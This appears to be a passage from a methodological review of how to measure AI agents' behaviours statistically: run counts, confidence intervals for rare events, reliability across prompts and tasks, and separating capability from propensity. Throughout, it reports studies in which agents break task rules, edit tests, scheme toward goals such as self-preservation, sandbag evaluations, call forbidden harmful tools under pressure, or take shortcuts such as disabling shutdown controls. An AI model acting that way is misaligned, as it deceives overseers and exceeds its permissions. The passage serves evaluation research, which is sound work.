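The best choice in the table depends on how much it costs to write a scenario. If writing one costs c times as much as a single run, the cheapest number of runs per model on each scenario is √(cR/2D). In our case, each model should run a scenario five times if writing it costs as much as ten runs, and only once if writing it costs almost nothing. In practice, two runs are a sensible minimum, because researchers cannot estimate run variance from a single run.

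In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. His value of 1/9 for D appears to be a mistake. His stated assumptions give 1/12, which would change the two results to 12.9 and 6.8 points, but repetition would help about as much.

Researchers have to estimate D and R from a pilot study or earlier data, and estimates from a small pilot can be badly wrong. They should also set δ to the smallest difference that would affect a decision, before seeing the results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives a cautionary example in which one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 after a single run of five tasks. The lead on one task was 0.300, which added 0.060 to the five-task average, more than the entire difference. After three new runs per task, the lead on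 that task was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035, too small to distinguish from chance.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* includes a power analysis based on the measured variation between runs of the whole benchmark. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the smallest measured, detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 runs per agent.

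These numbers are narrower in scope than the table's because the analysis covers only run variation on a fixed set of tasks, which sets D to zero. That is appropriate for a claim about those 500 tasks alone, but D still matters for a claim about software problems in general. If D were 0.04, the standard error would be at least 0.9 points however many runs were used, which is too large to detect a 2-point difference with 80% power.

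### Fifty-two runs of one task

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, September 2026) took the opposite approach and repeated a single task many times, for a total of 584 runs. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and had to improve it. The researchers scored the result on a million flights that the agent never saw, using AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715.

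After a broad trial with three runs of each combination, the researchers chose three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) and ran each with two models, 52 times per combination. The average scores of these six agents, excluding runs that broke the task's rules, spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same agent (0.0107). When they compared agents with the same model using three runs each, the agent with the lower true average scored higher in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

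They then ran the three harnesses with a larger model from the same family as one of the first two, again 52 times each. It scored 0.0091 higher than the smaller model, a difference of 7.1 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even so, comparing one run of each would have favoured the smaller model 28% of the time. They estimate that detecting this improvement takes about 21 runs per agent, and that separating the best and worst harness on one model takes 39 to 113. They chose those gaps after seeing the data, so the gaps are probably too large and the run counts too small.

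The study has only one task, so it cannot estimate D, but a further check suggests how much D could matter. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the range of the six averages fell from 0.0095 to 0.0021, and the larger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027. The 52 runs had given precise estimates of the differences for one year's flights, but most of the difference did not carry over to the next year.

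### Rare behaviours

The usual formula for a confidence interval breaks down when a behaviour is rare. If it never occurs, the estimated standard error is zero, as though the researchers had proved that it never would. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates are compatible with the observed count. For a proportion p in n independent runs, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

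where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

In the flight study's main experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules by training on data reserved for evaluation or using information from the batch of flights they were scoring. The count ranged from zero of 52 runs for two agents to five of 52 for Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash. The Wilson interval is 0% to 7% for an agent with no cases and 4% to 21% for the agent with five. An exact test comparing five cases with none gives a p-value of 0.057, so even with 52 runs per agent, it is unclear whether one breaks the rules more often than the other. Distinguishing a true rate of 2% from one of 8% with 80% power would take about 200 independent runs of each agent.

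Observing no cases in a set of runs can still rule out high rates. If the true rate is q, the probability of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest plausible rate, which is about 3/n. Zero cases in 52 runs exclude rates above about 5.6%, and zero in 100 exclude rates above about 3%. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 runs with no cases, and excluding 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

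These limits depend on the runs being independent. Suppose an agent never edits the tests in five runs of each of 20 jobs. If the behaviour depends entirely on the job, five runs of a job are no more informative than one, and the agent might still edit the tests in up to 14% of similar jobs.

### Comparing many models

A benchmark with ten models has 45 possible pairs. If all ten behaved identically and we tested every pair at the 5% level, we would expect about two false differences. Picking the most striking pair after seeing the results has the same effect as testing them all. The p-value of 0.057 above is therefore too low, because it comes from the widest of the 15 gaps between six agents.

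The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 45 pairs, a difference would need a p-value below 0.0011. To keep 80% power under this rule, either the true difference must be about 1.5 times as large or the study needs a little over twice as many scenarios. Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as many false hypotheses. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A researcher who names one or two comparisons in advance has much less to correct for.

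Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested whether the larger model helped some harnesses more than others. The larger model raised the score by 0.0152 in pi and by 0.0055 in OpenCode. The difference between these gains had a p-value of 0.003 after Holm's correction for the three pairs of harnesses. They treat the result as exploratory because the correction doesn't account for their decision to look for such a pattern. Their caution seems justified, since the same difference was only 1.3 standard errors from zero on the following year's flights.

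## Do behavioural differences recur across runs, prompts and tasks?

A difference that is well established under one set of conditions can shrink under another. In the flight study, for example, the larger model's advantage shrank on the following year's flights. Anyone who claims that B cheats more than A therefore needs to state which conditions the claim covers.

We can use four tests to check whether a difference recurs, ordered here from easiest to pass to hardest. We can run the same prompts again with new seeds, reword the prompts without changing the task, write new scenarios of the same kind (such as 20 more programming jobs), or move both agents to different tasks and harnesses. If agent B cheats more than agent A only in the first test, we have learned only how they compare on those prompts. If the difference appears in all four tests, we can start to predict how the two agents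 will compare in an unfamiliar setting.

### Measures of reliability

Most of the measures for these tests come from psychology. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between two administrations of the same test. To measure it for agents, we could run a benchmark twice on a group of models and correlate the two sets of scores. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between two versions of a test that should measure the same thing, such as a benchmark with its original instructions and the same benchmark with reworded ones.

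Split-half reliability needs only one round of data. Researchers divide each model's runs at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages across models. This understates the reliability of the full data, because each half contains only half the runs. Let V be the variance of the models' true rates and E the error variance of a half's average. The correlation between the halves is then r = V/(V + E). Using all the runs cuts the error variance to E/2, so the reliability of the full average is V/(V + E/2), which is equal to

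2r / (1 + r)

The Spearman–Brown correction estimates the reliability of a full set of runs from the correlation between its two halves. If the halves correlate at 0.6, for example, the full set has a reliability of 0.75. More generally, if a set of runs has reliability r, a set k times as large has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Rank stability concerns only the order of the models. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Like ordinary correlations, it stays the same when a change affects all the models equally. If rewording the instructions doubled every model's cheating rate, the correlation between the two versions would still be 1, although the gap between any two models would have doubled.

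### How large gaps make rankings look stable

All these measures depend on how much the models differ and how precisely we measure them. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether language models drop a conclusion when new evidence defeats it. Software generates the test conversations, so a new seed produces new scenarios. To check whether the results were stable, the researchers built an extra set of 1,200 examples from 20 seeds. In the main test, seven of the ten model configurations had average accuracies of 46.2%, 47.0%, 53.2%, 70.8%, 72.5%, 73.5% and 78.3%.

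Suppose these are the true averages and each model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points from seed to seed. The variance between models is then 188 and the variance between seeds is 9, so the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between models, is 188/197, or 0.95. If we keep only the four best of the seven models, which are within 8 points of each other, the same variation between seeds gives an intraclass correlation of 0.53. The second and third models are one point apart and would swap places under about four seeds in ten, so the correlation of 0.95 for the whole group would not help someone choose between them.

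Rankings from repeated runs can also look consistent just because a few models are far ahead of the rest. *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on moving objects around a simulated three-dimensional world that they could see only through images. On the 44 hardest instances, scores ranged from 4.8 to 79.1, and three models were clearly ahead of the rest. If these three came out on top in every rerun, but the order within the top three and among the other seven were random, the rankings from two reruns would still have a rank correlation of 0.64 on average. Researchers who report a rank correlation should therefore also calculate it for just the models that readers are likely to compare.

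### Scenarios or models as the groups

An intraclass correlation measures different things depending on how we group the runs, and only grouping by model can support a claim that agents differ. Suppose every model always edits the tests in the same ten of our 20 jobs and never in the other ten. The intraclass correlation is 1 when the runs are grouped by job, because the job completely determines the behaviour, and 0 when they are grouped by model, because the models all behave alike. If instead B edits the tests in every run and A in none, the value is 1 when the runs are grouped by model and 0 when they are grouped by job.

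Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, grouped runs by scenario. They ran most models 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require several steps and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. They treat the intraclass correlation as a measure of an agent's consistency, and advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises.

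This advice is hard to defend, because the intraclass correlation can rise when an agent becomes less consistent. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% correctly and had an intraclass correlation of 0.304. GPT-5 with web search answered 44.2% correctly and had an intraclass correlation of 0.629, which Mustahsan and colleagues interpret as a large gain in consistency. But their figures imply that the variance between runs was about 0.04 per question for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o was more consistent because it nearly always failed, and its intraclass correlation was low because its success rate hardly varied from question to question.

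The opposite happened on FRAMES, where GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o with search (77% against 64%) but had a lower intraclass correlation (0.496 against 0.735). About two-thirds of that drop came from smaller differences between questions and a third from greater variance between runs. The researchers also recommend reporting the variance between runs, which measures consistency more directly.

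With few runs, their estimates are also too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the intraclass correlation was 0.428 with two runs per question and fell steadily to 0.304 with 64. This happens because they estimate the variance between questions from each question's average score, and an average of two runs contains a lot of run-to-run variation. Dividing the variance between runs by the number of runs per question, then subtracting the result from the estimated variance between questions, would remove most of this error.

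### The same prompt again

How consistent an agent is across runs depends on which part of its behaviour we measure. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a free hour and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request, so the variation came from the models. The study measured how similar two runs were in the tools the model called and the arguments it gave them, such as dates and search terms.

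Yagubyan measured the similarity of two runs' tool sequences by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Argument similarity was the share of arguments that the two runs had in common at each step. Average similarity was 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments, while fewer than 5% of final messages matched word for word. The difference between tools and arguments is partly due to the measures. One extra call early in a run lowers tool similarity only slightly, but it shifts every later step, so the argument measure then compares calls that don't correspond.

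The tool measure had a split-half reliability of 0.66. If this is the correlation between two halves of five runs each, the Spearman–Brown correction gives a reliability of 0.80 for all ten runs. If 0.66 already includes the correction, increasing the number of runs from ten to 30, the minimum Yagubyan recommends for future work, would raise the reliability to 0.85.

The six models differed significantly in the consistency of their tool sequences (p = 0.003), largely because Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71 and the others scored between 0.87 and 0.92. The consistency of their arguments did not differ significantly between models (p = 0.15), but task ambiguity had a significant effect on it. Yagubyan therefore concludes that developers should make their tasks less ambiguous before they switch models.

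But a non-significant test does not show that the models are equal. Their average argument consistency ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4o to 0.81 for GPT-4.1-mini. The choice of model accounted for 8% of the variance, about the same as ambiguity, which accounted for 8% to 9% when converted to the same scale. But the test for models had less power to detect an effect of that size, because it compared six models rather than two groups of tasks. It also ignored the fact that all six models attempted the same tasks, and pairing the results by task would have made it more precise.

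To show that two agents are practically equal, researchers must choose the largest difference that would not matter and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.1, these data could not show practical equality, because the interval for GPT-4o's consistency alone runs from 0.41 to 0.74.

### Reworded prompts

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested models on both repeated and reworded prompts. In their basic item, a model chooses between a 50% chance of winning 20 game tokens and a smaller amount for certain. They varied the certain amount from 5 to 15 in steps of one and presented each choice 50 times. A model's certainty equivalent is the certain amount at which it is equally likely to choose either option. A risk-averse model has a certainty equivalent well below the gamble's average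 payoff of 10. A risk-neutral model has one of about 9.5, presumably because it chooses the gamble over 9 certain tokens but takes 10 certain tokens over the gamble.

The table gives the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent across repeats of the same prompt, and the largest difference between versions when the prompt was changed. The changes included swapping the order of the options, presenting the 11 choices together or separately, and changing the answer format. Another 37 versions reworded or restructured the prompt, and 31 added a sentence that should not affect the choice. For these two sets, the figures cover only the 80% of versions that varied least. All figures are in game tokens.

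| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Rewordings | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentences | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

Throughout the table, a larger number means less stability. Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models by the paper's definitions, although the paper's text describes it as "substantially more stable" than the others.

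The stability of the other three may not reflect a stable attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested 15 OpenAI models from five generations and found that newer models were generally more stable and closer to risk neutrality. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff and choose the larger number, which gives the same answer however the prompt is worded. This fits the finding that early models came closer to neutrality when they saw all the choices together or explained their reasoning first, since both make the calculation easier.

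Older models more often let the details of the situation outweigh the numbers, but their departures from neutrality were not due to an inability to calculate. Most models stated the average payoff in at least 93% of the replies that went against it, and usually stated it correctly.

A test can have excellent test-retest reliability and still not distinguish between models if they all follow the same calculation. In a similar item, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had a certainty equivalent of 9.50. Opus 5's was 9.10, but this difference of 0.40 is smaller than the shift from any of the changes the researchers made to the wording or format of its prompts. Results from a single wording therefore can't establish that Opus 5 is more cautious than the other two.

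### New scenarios

Opus 5's caution is easier to see across a range of scenarios, but its size varies greatly between them. When the game tokens went to a human user instead of the model, Opus 5's certainty equivalent fell to 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50. When the tokens went to another AI system, the two models' certainty equivalents were almost identical, at 9.48 and 9.50.

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic scenarios, such as choosing a crop variety or investing a pension fund. In six of them, Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed amount more than 20% below the gamble's average payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so only in the pension fund scenario. Opus 5 was most cautious in scenarios about an AI system's own autonomy and influence. We can fairly describe Opus 5 as more risk-averse than GPT-5.6 Sol on average over these scenarios, but we expect little or no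 difference in many of them.

Which of two models is more cautious can also change with the scenario. In gambles for money, Claude Sonnet 5 was more cautious than Opus 5. It gave up about 10% of the average payoff for certainty when the average was $10 and 24% when it was $10 million, compared with about 5% and 15% for Opus 5. With game tokens for a human user, Sonnet 5 was almost risk-neutral and Opus 5 was clearly risk-averse.

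Stability under rewording did not guarantee stability under larger changes either. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly reacted to rewording, but it was neutral at $10 and gave up about 8% of the average payoff at $10 million. The small models Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of neutrality at every amount. A benchmark that used only small sums would not have shown this difference.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues excluded it from their analysis. In the scenario about AI autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option came first. If researchers dropped the refusals, the order of the options would largely determine which answers remained. They should report the refusal rate for each version of a prompt alongside the choices.

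These results come from single hypothetical choices, which the researchers warn may not predict what a model does as an agent. They are still useful as a test of method, because changing one detail at a time shows which differences depend on that detail.

### New tasks and harnesses

Zhao and colleagues tested recurrence over a much wider range of conditions, using trajectories published by other researchers. They collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks, removed unsuitable ones, and sampled up to 30 from each combination of model, task category and harness. This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses in 12 task categories, including software engineering, customer dialogue and web use.

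Of the 318 features, 211 describe actions. The language model GPT-OSS-120B labelled every step of each trajectory with categories such as planning, reasoning or executing. The action features measure how often each category occurs, which categories occur together, which follow which, and at what stage of the run they occur. The other 107 features describe language, for example the percentage of words that express politeness.

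Different models had worked on different tasks in different harnesses, so the raw averages were not comparable. For each feature, the researchers fitted a mixed model, a regression that combines fixed and random effects:

feature value = overall mean + task effect + harness effect + model effect + error

The task and harness effects are fixed, so the regression estimates a separate number for each task category and each harness. The model effects are random, so the regression treats them as draws from a normal distribution. The researchers then subtracted the task and harness effects from every trajectory. Some harnesses mostly run one model. Without model effects in the regression, the harness effects would include that model's habits, and subtracting them would remove those habits from the data. The researchers dropped harnesses that had run only one model, because the regression can't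 separate the harness's effect from the model's in those cases.

The adjustment assumes that a harness changes every model by the same amount. If a harness makes model B plan more but has no effect on model A, subtracting the average effect will not remove the difference the harness created between them.

Each feature then had to pass three filters.

| Filter | What it compares | Minimum | Features left |
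|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Random halves of a model's trajectories in one task category | Corrected split-half reliability of 0.70 | 179 |
| Consistency | Models' averages in different task categories | Average correlation of 0.30 | 118 |
| Discriminability | Variance between models as a share of the total | Intraclass correlation of 0.10 | 79 |

The share of an agent's behaviour that consists of planning passed all three tests. Averaged over many trajectories, the amount a model plans in one kind of task is very repeatable (0.96). The model's position relative to other models carries over only moderately to another kind of task (0.52), and a single trajectory is a poor guide to which model produced it (0.24).

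### What the features and thresholds build in

The surviving features are stable because the filters selected them for stability. The proportion that survived, only a quarter, is more informative. The first filter removed 139 features, the second removed 61 that were stable within a task category but did not carry over well enough to others, and the third removed 39 that hardly distinguished between models.

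The number of features that pass depends on the thresholds. The minimum of 0.70 for stability is a convention in psychology. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.30 for consistency because correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed it. This is a fairly low bar, because with a correlation of 0.30 between two tasks, a model's position in one accounts for only 9% of the variance in the other. They set the minimum for the intraclass correlation partly by looking at their data, where most values were close to zero. A feature can pass even when 90% of its variance is between trajectories of the same model. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging 30 independent trajectories would still measure such a feature with a reliability of 0.77, so it can be useful for describing a model even though it is little help in predicting any one run.

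The filters test some kinds of recurrence better than others. The first compares trajectories from different problems in the same category, so it is not a pure test-retest measure. The second compares behaviour across tasks but not across harnesses. The paper concludes that the traits hold across both tasks and harnesses, but for harnesses it relies on the adjustment. Prasad and colleagues tested the role of the harness more directly by rerunning two of their agents in a shared one.

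To summarise the 79 features, Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together across models. They found six factors:

- A planful model states what it will do next at almost every step.
- A deliberate model analyses what it has just observed before it acts.
- A talkative model writes full sentences instead of terse notes.
- A responsible model writes as if it were working with the reader, using words such as "we", "you" and "please".
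- An energetic model narrates its own checks in an upbeat tone.
- An absolutist model often uses words such as "no", "never" and "always".

These factors did not depend heavily on any one kind of task. The researchers repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different task category each time. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared in almost the same form in all 12 repeats, while the absolutist factor was the least stable.

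The "responsible" factor measures social language, so a high score on it does not show that a model will refrain from editing the tests. The study is evidence that some differences in working style recur, but it does not test whether differences in cheating, refusal or risk-taking do, because none of its features records those behaviours.

There is also some doubt about the action features, because GPT-OSS-120B's labels agreed only weakly with a human annotator's on a sample of 56 steps. Kappa was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Although random labelling errors would lower a feature's reliability, systematic errors can raise it. If GPT-OSS-120B labels a certain phrase as planning, a model that always uses that phrase will look planful in every task. The planful factor clearly measures something that recurs, but it may reflect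 how a model writes about its work more than how much it plans.

### Do the recurring traits follow success?

Task success explains at most a modest part of the differences between models in the recurring traits, and apparently almost none of the differences in how deliberate or talkative a model is. If the traits were by-products of doing the tasks well, they should correlate with success. Across models, the correlation with average task success was 0.38 for planful, −0.31 for responsible, −0.20 for energetic, −0.11 for absolutist, 0.06 for deliberate and zero for talkative.

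However, these correlations may underestimate the true ones. The models attempted different tasks, so their average success depends partly on how hard their tasks were. The researchers also balanced successful and failed runs in their sample, and if they calculated success from that sample, the balancing would have hidden some of the differences in success between models. With about 80 models, a correlation of 0.06 is also compatible with true values from about −0.16 to 0.28. Success on these tasks also differs from general capability, which must be measured and adjusted for separately.

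Several traits correlated more strongly with release date than with success. Newer models tended to score lower on responsible (a correlation of −0.68) and energetic (−0.53), and higher on planful (0.42). Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent work rewards short, plan-driven messages over the conversational style of earlier models. If they are right, some of these differences may reflect when and how developers trained the models, and the gaps might be smaller between models from the same period.

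## How can a test separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do?

If agent A edits the tests less often than agent B, the simplest way to find out whether A can edit them is to tell it to. Researchers need two versions of each scenario, one that lets the agent choose how to do the job (the propensity condition) and one that instructs it to perform the behaviour (the capability condition). The files, tools, time limit and scorer have to be the same in both, because a change in any of them could also change the result.

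### What researchers change between the conditions

Papers use the words "capability" and "propensity" for different set-ups, so readers need to check what the researchers changed. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) studies scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with its task. The researchers ran 400 scenarios under seven set-ups, which varied whether the agent had a long-term goal such as self-preservation, a threat of replacement, monitoring, and hints about how to pursue the goal. They define a set-up as "capability-oriented" if it includes an explicit goal or a hint, but in their results they treat the set-ups with a goal and no hint as tests of propensity. The choice of label matters because scheming rates differed widely between set-ups. With every factor switched off, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. With a goal and no hint, the four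 models whose rates the paper states schemed in 74% to 81%.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) instead varies whether the agent is allowed to take a shortcut. The rules usually forbid it, but two versions of each task allow it. Allowing the shortcut is a weaker test of ability than telling the agent to take it. An agent that takes the shortcut has shown that it can, but one that doesn't may not have needed it.

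With a capability condition and a propensity condition for the same scenario, there are four possible results.

| When told to | When free to choose | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Does it | Does it | The agent can do it and sometimes chooses to. |
| Does it | Does not | The agent can do it but holds back under these conditions. |
| Does not | Does not | The agent may be unable, so its clean record tells us little about its tendency. |
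| Does not | Does it | The agent probably can do it but refused when told to. Otherwise the free case was an accident or a scoring error. |

### Working out how often an agent tries

Real agents rarely fall neatly into one row, because they succeed in some runs and fail in others. If the scorer counts only completed behaviour, the rate it records is

completion rate = attempt rate × success rate of attempts

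An agent that always obeys will attempt the behaviour in every run of the capability condition, so its completion rate there equals its success rate when it tries. Dividing its completion rate in the propensity condition by that success rate gives its attempt rate, the share of propensity runs in which it tried the behaviour.

| | Edits the tests when free | Edits the tests when told to | Implied attempt rate |
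|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 15% | 90% | 17% |

When free to choose, B completes the edit more than twice as often as A, but A appears to try slightly more often. A's low completion rate would then come from failing at the edit.

The data are too weak to establish this new order, though. For a ratio of two rates p and q, each from n independent runs, the standard error is approximately

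(p/q) × √((1 − p)/(np) + (1 − q)/(nq))

The standard error is 8.5 points for A and 4.0 for B, which makes it 9.4 points for the gap between them. The gap is 3.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −15 to 22. Detecting a gap of this size with 80% power would take about 6,200 runs in each of the four cells. Most of the error comes from A's six cases in the propensity condition, so extra runs would be most useful there.

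The calculation also assumes that the agents always obey in the capability condition. Suppose A refused in half of those runs. Its 30% success rate would then mean that it succeeded in 60% of the runs in which it tried, and its implied attempt rate in the propensity condition would fall from 20% to 10%, below B's.

The other assumption is that attempts succeed equally often in both conditions. An agent instructed to edit the tests also learns that editing them is possible, and may find them more easily. If so, attempts by an agent left to choose succeed less often than those by an instructed agent, and the calculation underestimates how often it tries. But an agent left to choose may try only when the edit looks easy, which would raise its success rate and make the calculation overestimate how often it tries.

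Researchers can avoid the division by scoring attempts directly. In our example, they could count any command that would have changed a test file if it had worked, even if the system blocked it. This requires a detector that recognises attempts correctly. In one task used by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, two runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted as shortcuts, apparently because the detector misclassified commands that only read a file as attempts to write to it.

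### Refusal and deliberate underperformance

A low rate in the capability condition doesn't prove inability. When Ruan and colleagues gave models detailed hints on how to scheme, o1 schemed in 98.0% of runs, o4-mini in 96.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only 68.7%. But with a goal and no hints, Claude schemed in 75.7% of runs. Dividing 75.7% by 68.7% would give an attempt rate of 110%, which is impossible, so at least one assumption behind the calculation must be wrong. Inability is an unlikely explanation for Claude's lower rate with hints, since it schemed more often with less help. The researchers suggest that its training holds it back, and the explicit hints may have made the misconduct easier for it to recognise and decline.

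These rates depend on a language model's judgement of each run. When the researchers compared this judge with human annotators, it found every case of scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83%. This combination is possible only if the judge flagged every run in the sample. The comparison therefore couldn't show how well the judge recognises honest runs, and the rates may be too high.

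Instructions can also have little effect on a model's propensities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured models' propensities without prompting and with prompts that asked for a specific level, from −3 to +3. On one propensity, a Llama 3.2 model scored about −0.2 when the prompt asked for +3, not far above its unprompted score of −0.6. We can't tell from these scores whether the model was unable to change or didn't follow the instruction.

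Refusals are usually visible in the trajectory, so researchers can count them separately from failed attempts. Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect. An agent may recognise that an evaluator is testing it for a dangerous ability and fail on purpose, which would make it look incapable. The attempt-and-success calculation would then overestimate how often the agent tries when it is free to choose.

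Evaluators can look for successes in the propensity condition. If A edits the tests in a job when it is free to choose, it had the ability in that run, even if it didn't edit them when told to. Evaluators can also write a harmless task that needs the same skill, such as correcting an acknowledged mistake in a test file. If A succeeds there but fails whenever the edit would be cheating, inability is no longer a good explanation.

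### Leaving out scenarios

If researchers deal with inability by dropping from each agent's results the scenarios that agent can't complete, they end up comparing the agents on different scenarios.

Suppose A can edit the tests in only six of the 20 jobs, and B can do so in those six and 12 others. In the capability condition, they score 30% and 90%, as before. Suppose also that both agents have the same tendency to cheat in every job, trying in 20% of runs on the six jobs and in 15% of runs on the other 12. Their completion rates when free will be 6% and 15%, again as before. If we count only the jobs where each agent can edit the tests, A's rate is 20% and B's is 17%, even though their tendencies are the same. A's rate is higher because it covers only the six jobs where both agents cheat most.

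Comparing the agents on the six jobs that both can complete would correctly show no difference, but the conclusion would apply only to those jobs. Researchers should also choose the jobs using a separate set of runs, because otherwise a lucky success in the capability condition could decide which jobs stay in. Refusals can also bias the comparison. If B refuses to edit the tests in certain jobs even when told to, it is probably least likely to cheat on those jobs, so dropping them as "impossible" would make B look more prone to cheating than it is.

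Ruan and colleagues gave four models a goal and a light hint, and kept a scenario only if at least one of them schemed. The scheming rates would therefore probably be lower in an unselected set of scenarios. The selection also makes the comparison between models less even, because three of the models in the main evaluation were used to select scenarios and the other two were not. For example, Qwen3-32B schemed in 98.9% of runs with a light hint, but some of those scenarios were in the benchmark because Qwen3-32B had schemed in them.

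### Making the behaviour easy

Another approach is to make the behaviour so easy that differences in ability should hardly matter. Sehwag and colleagues took this approach in PropensityBench, a benchmark that offers agents a safe tool and a harmful one for the same task. The agent's instructions name the harmful tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do. The agent must collect information with other tools before it can use the safe tool, while the harmful tool needs no inputs.

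However, the safe tool never works. Each correct call returns an error message that attributes the fault to the underlying system, not to the agent's request. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool. If it doesn't use the harmful tool, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, such as a closer deadline, a financial loss or the threat of replacement. The benchmark tests each of its 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure. The score is the percentage of these tests in which the agent calls the harmful tool at any point.

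The table gives the average scores over three evaluations. The last column repeats the pressure test with a harmless-sounding name for the harmful tool.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
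| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

The models rank differently under pressure. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the harmful tool about as rarely as Claude Sonnet 4, but under pressure its rate was more than six times Claude's. Misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain the high rates, because when the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, they said "no" over 99% of the time.

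The score measures whether an agent uses the harmful tool at any point before the test ends, so an agent can score high even if it is unlikely to use the tool at any given stage. There are 13 stages, one before the messages start and one after each message. An agent with a constant 5% chance of using the tool at each stage would score 49%. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is not comparable with the rate at which A or B edits the tests in a single job.

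Ability may also affect the scores more than the researchers intended. To use the safe tool, an agent has to find the right information, but any agent can call the harmful one. A weak model might therefore turn to the harmful tool because it can't work out how to use the safe one. This could partly explain why Qwen 3 8B scored 57.8% without pressure, but it is much less likely to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37.1%. The researchers list a competency score for using the tools among their metrics but leave it out of their main results table. Qwen 3 8B's score under pressure also appears to be wrong. It is reported as 75.2%, but it should be the average of the model's scores in four risk areas, such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and those average 70%.

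The benchmark's public leaderboard lists the same 12 models. Sehwag and colleagues last updated it in November 2025, so it has no scores for models released in 2026.

### *Instrumental Choices*

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested newer models on seven office and computing tasks they wrote, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. They made the honest route work in most of the tasks. In one, a team is about to run out of credits for its cloud services. The team can scale down its services and ask for an extension, or the agent can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts include using someone else's account to submit a job and disabling the controls that are about to shut a machine down.

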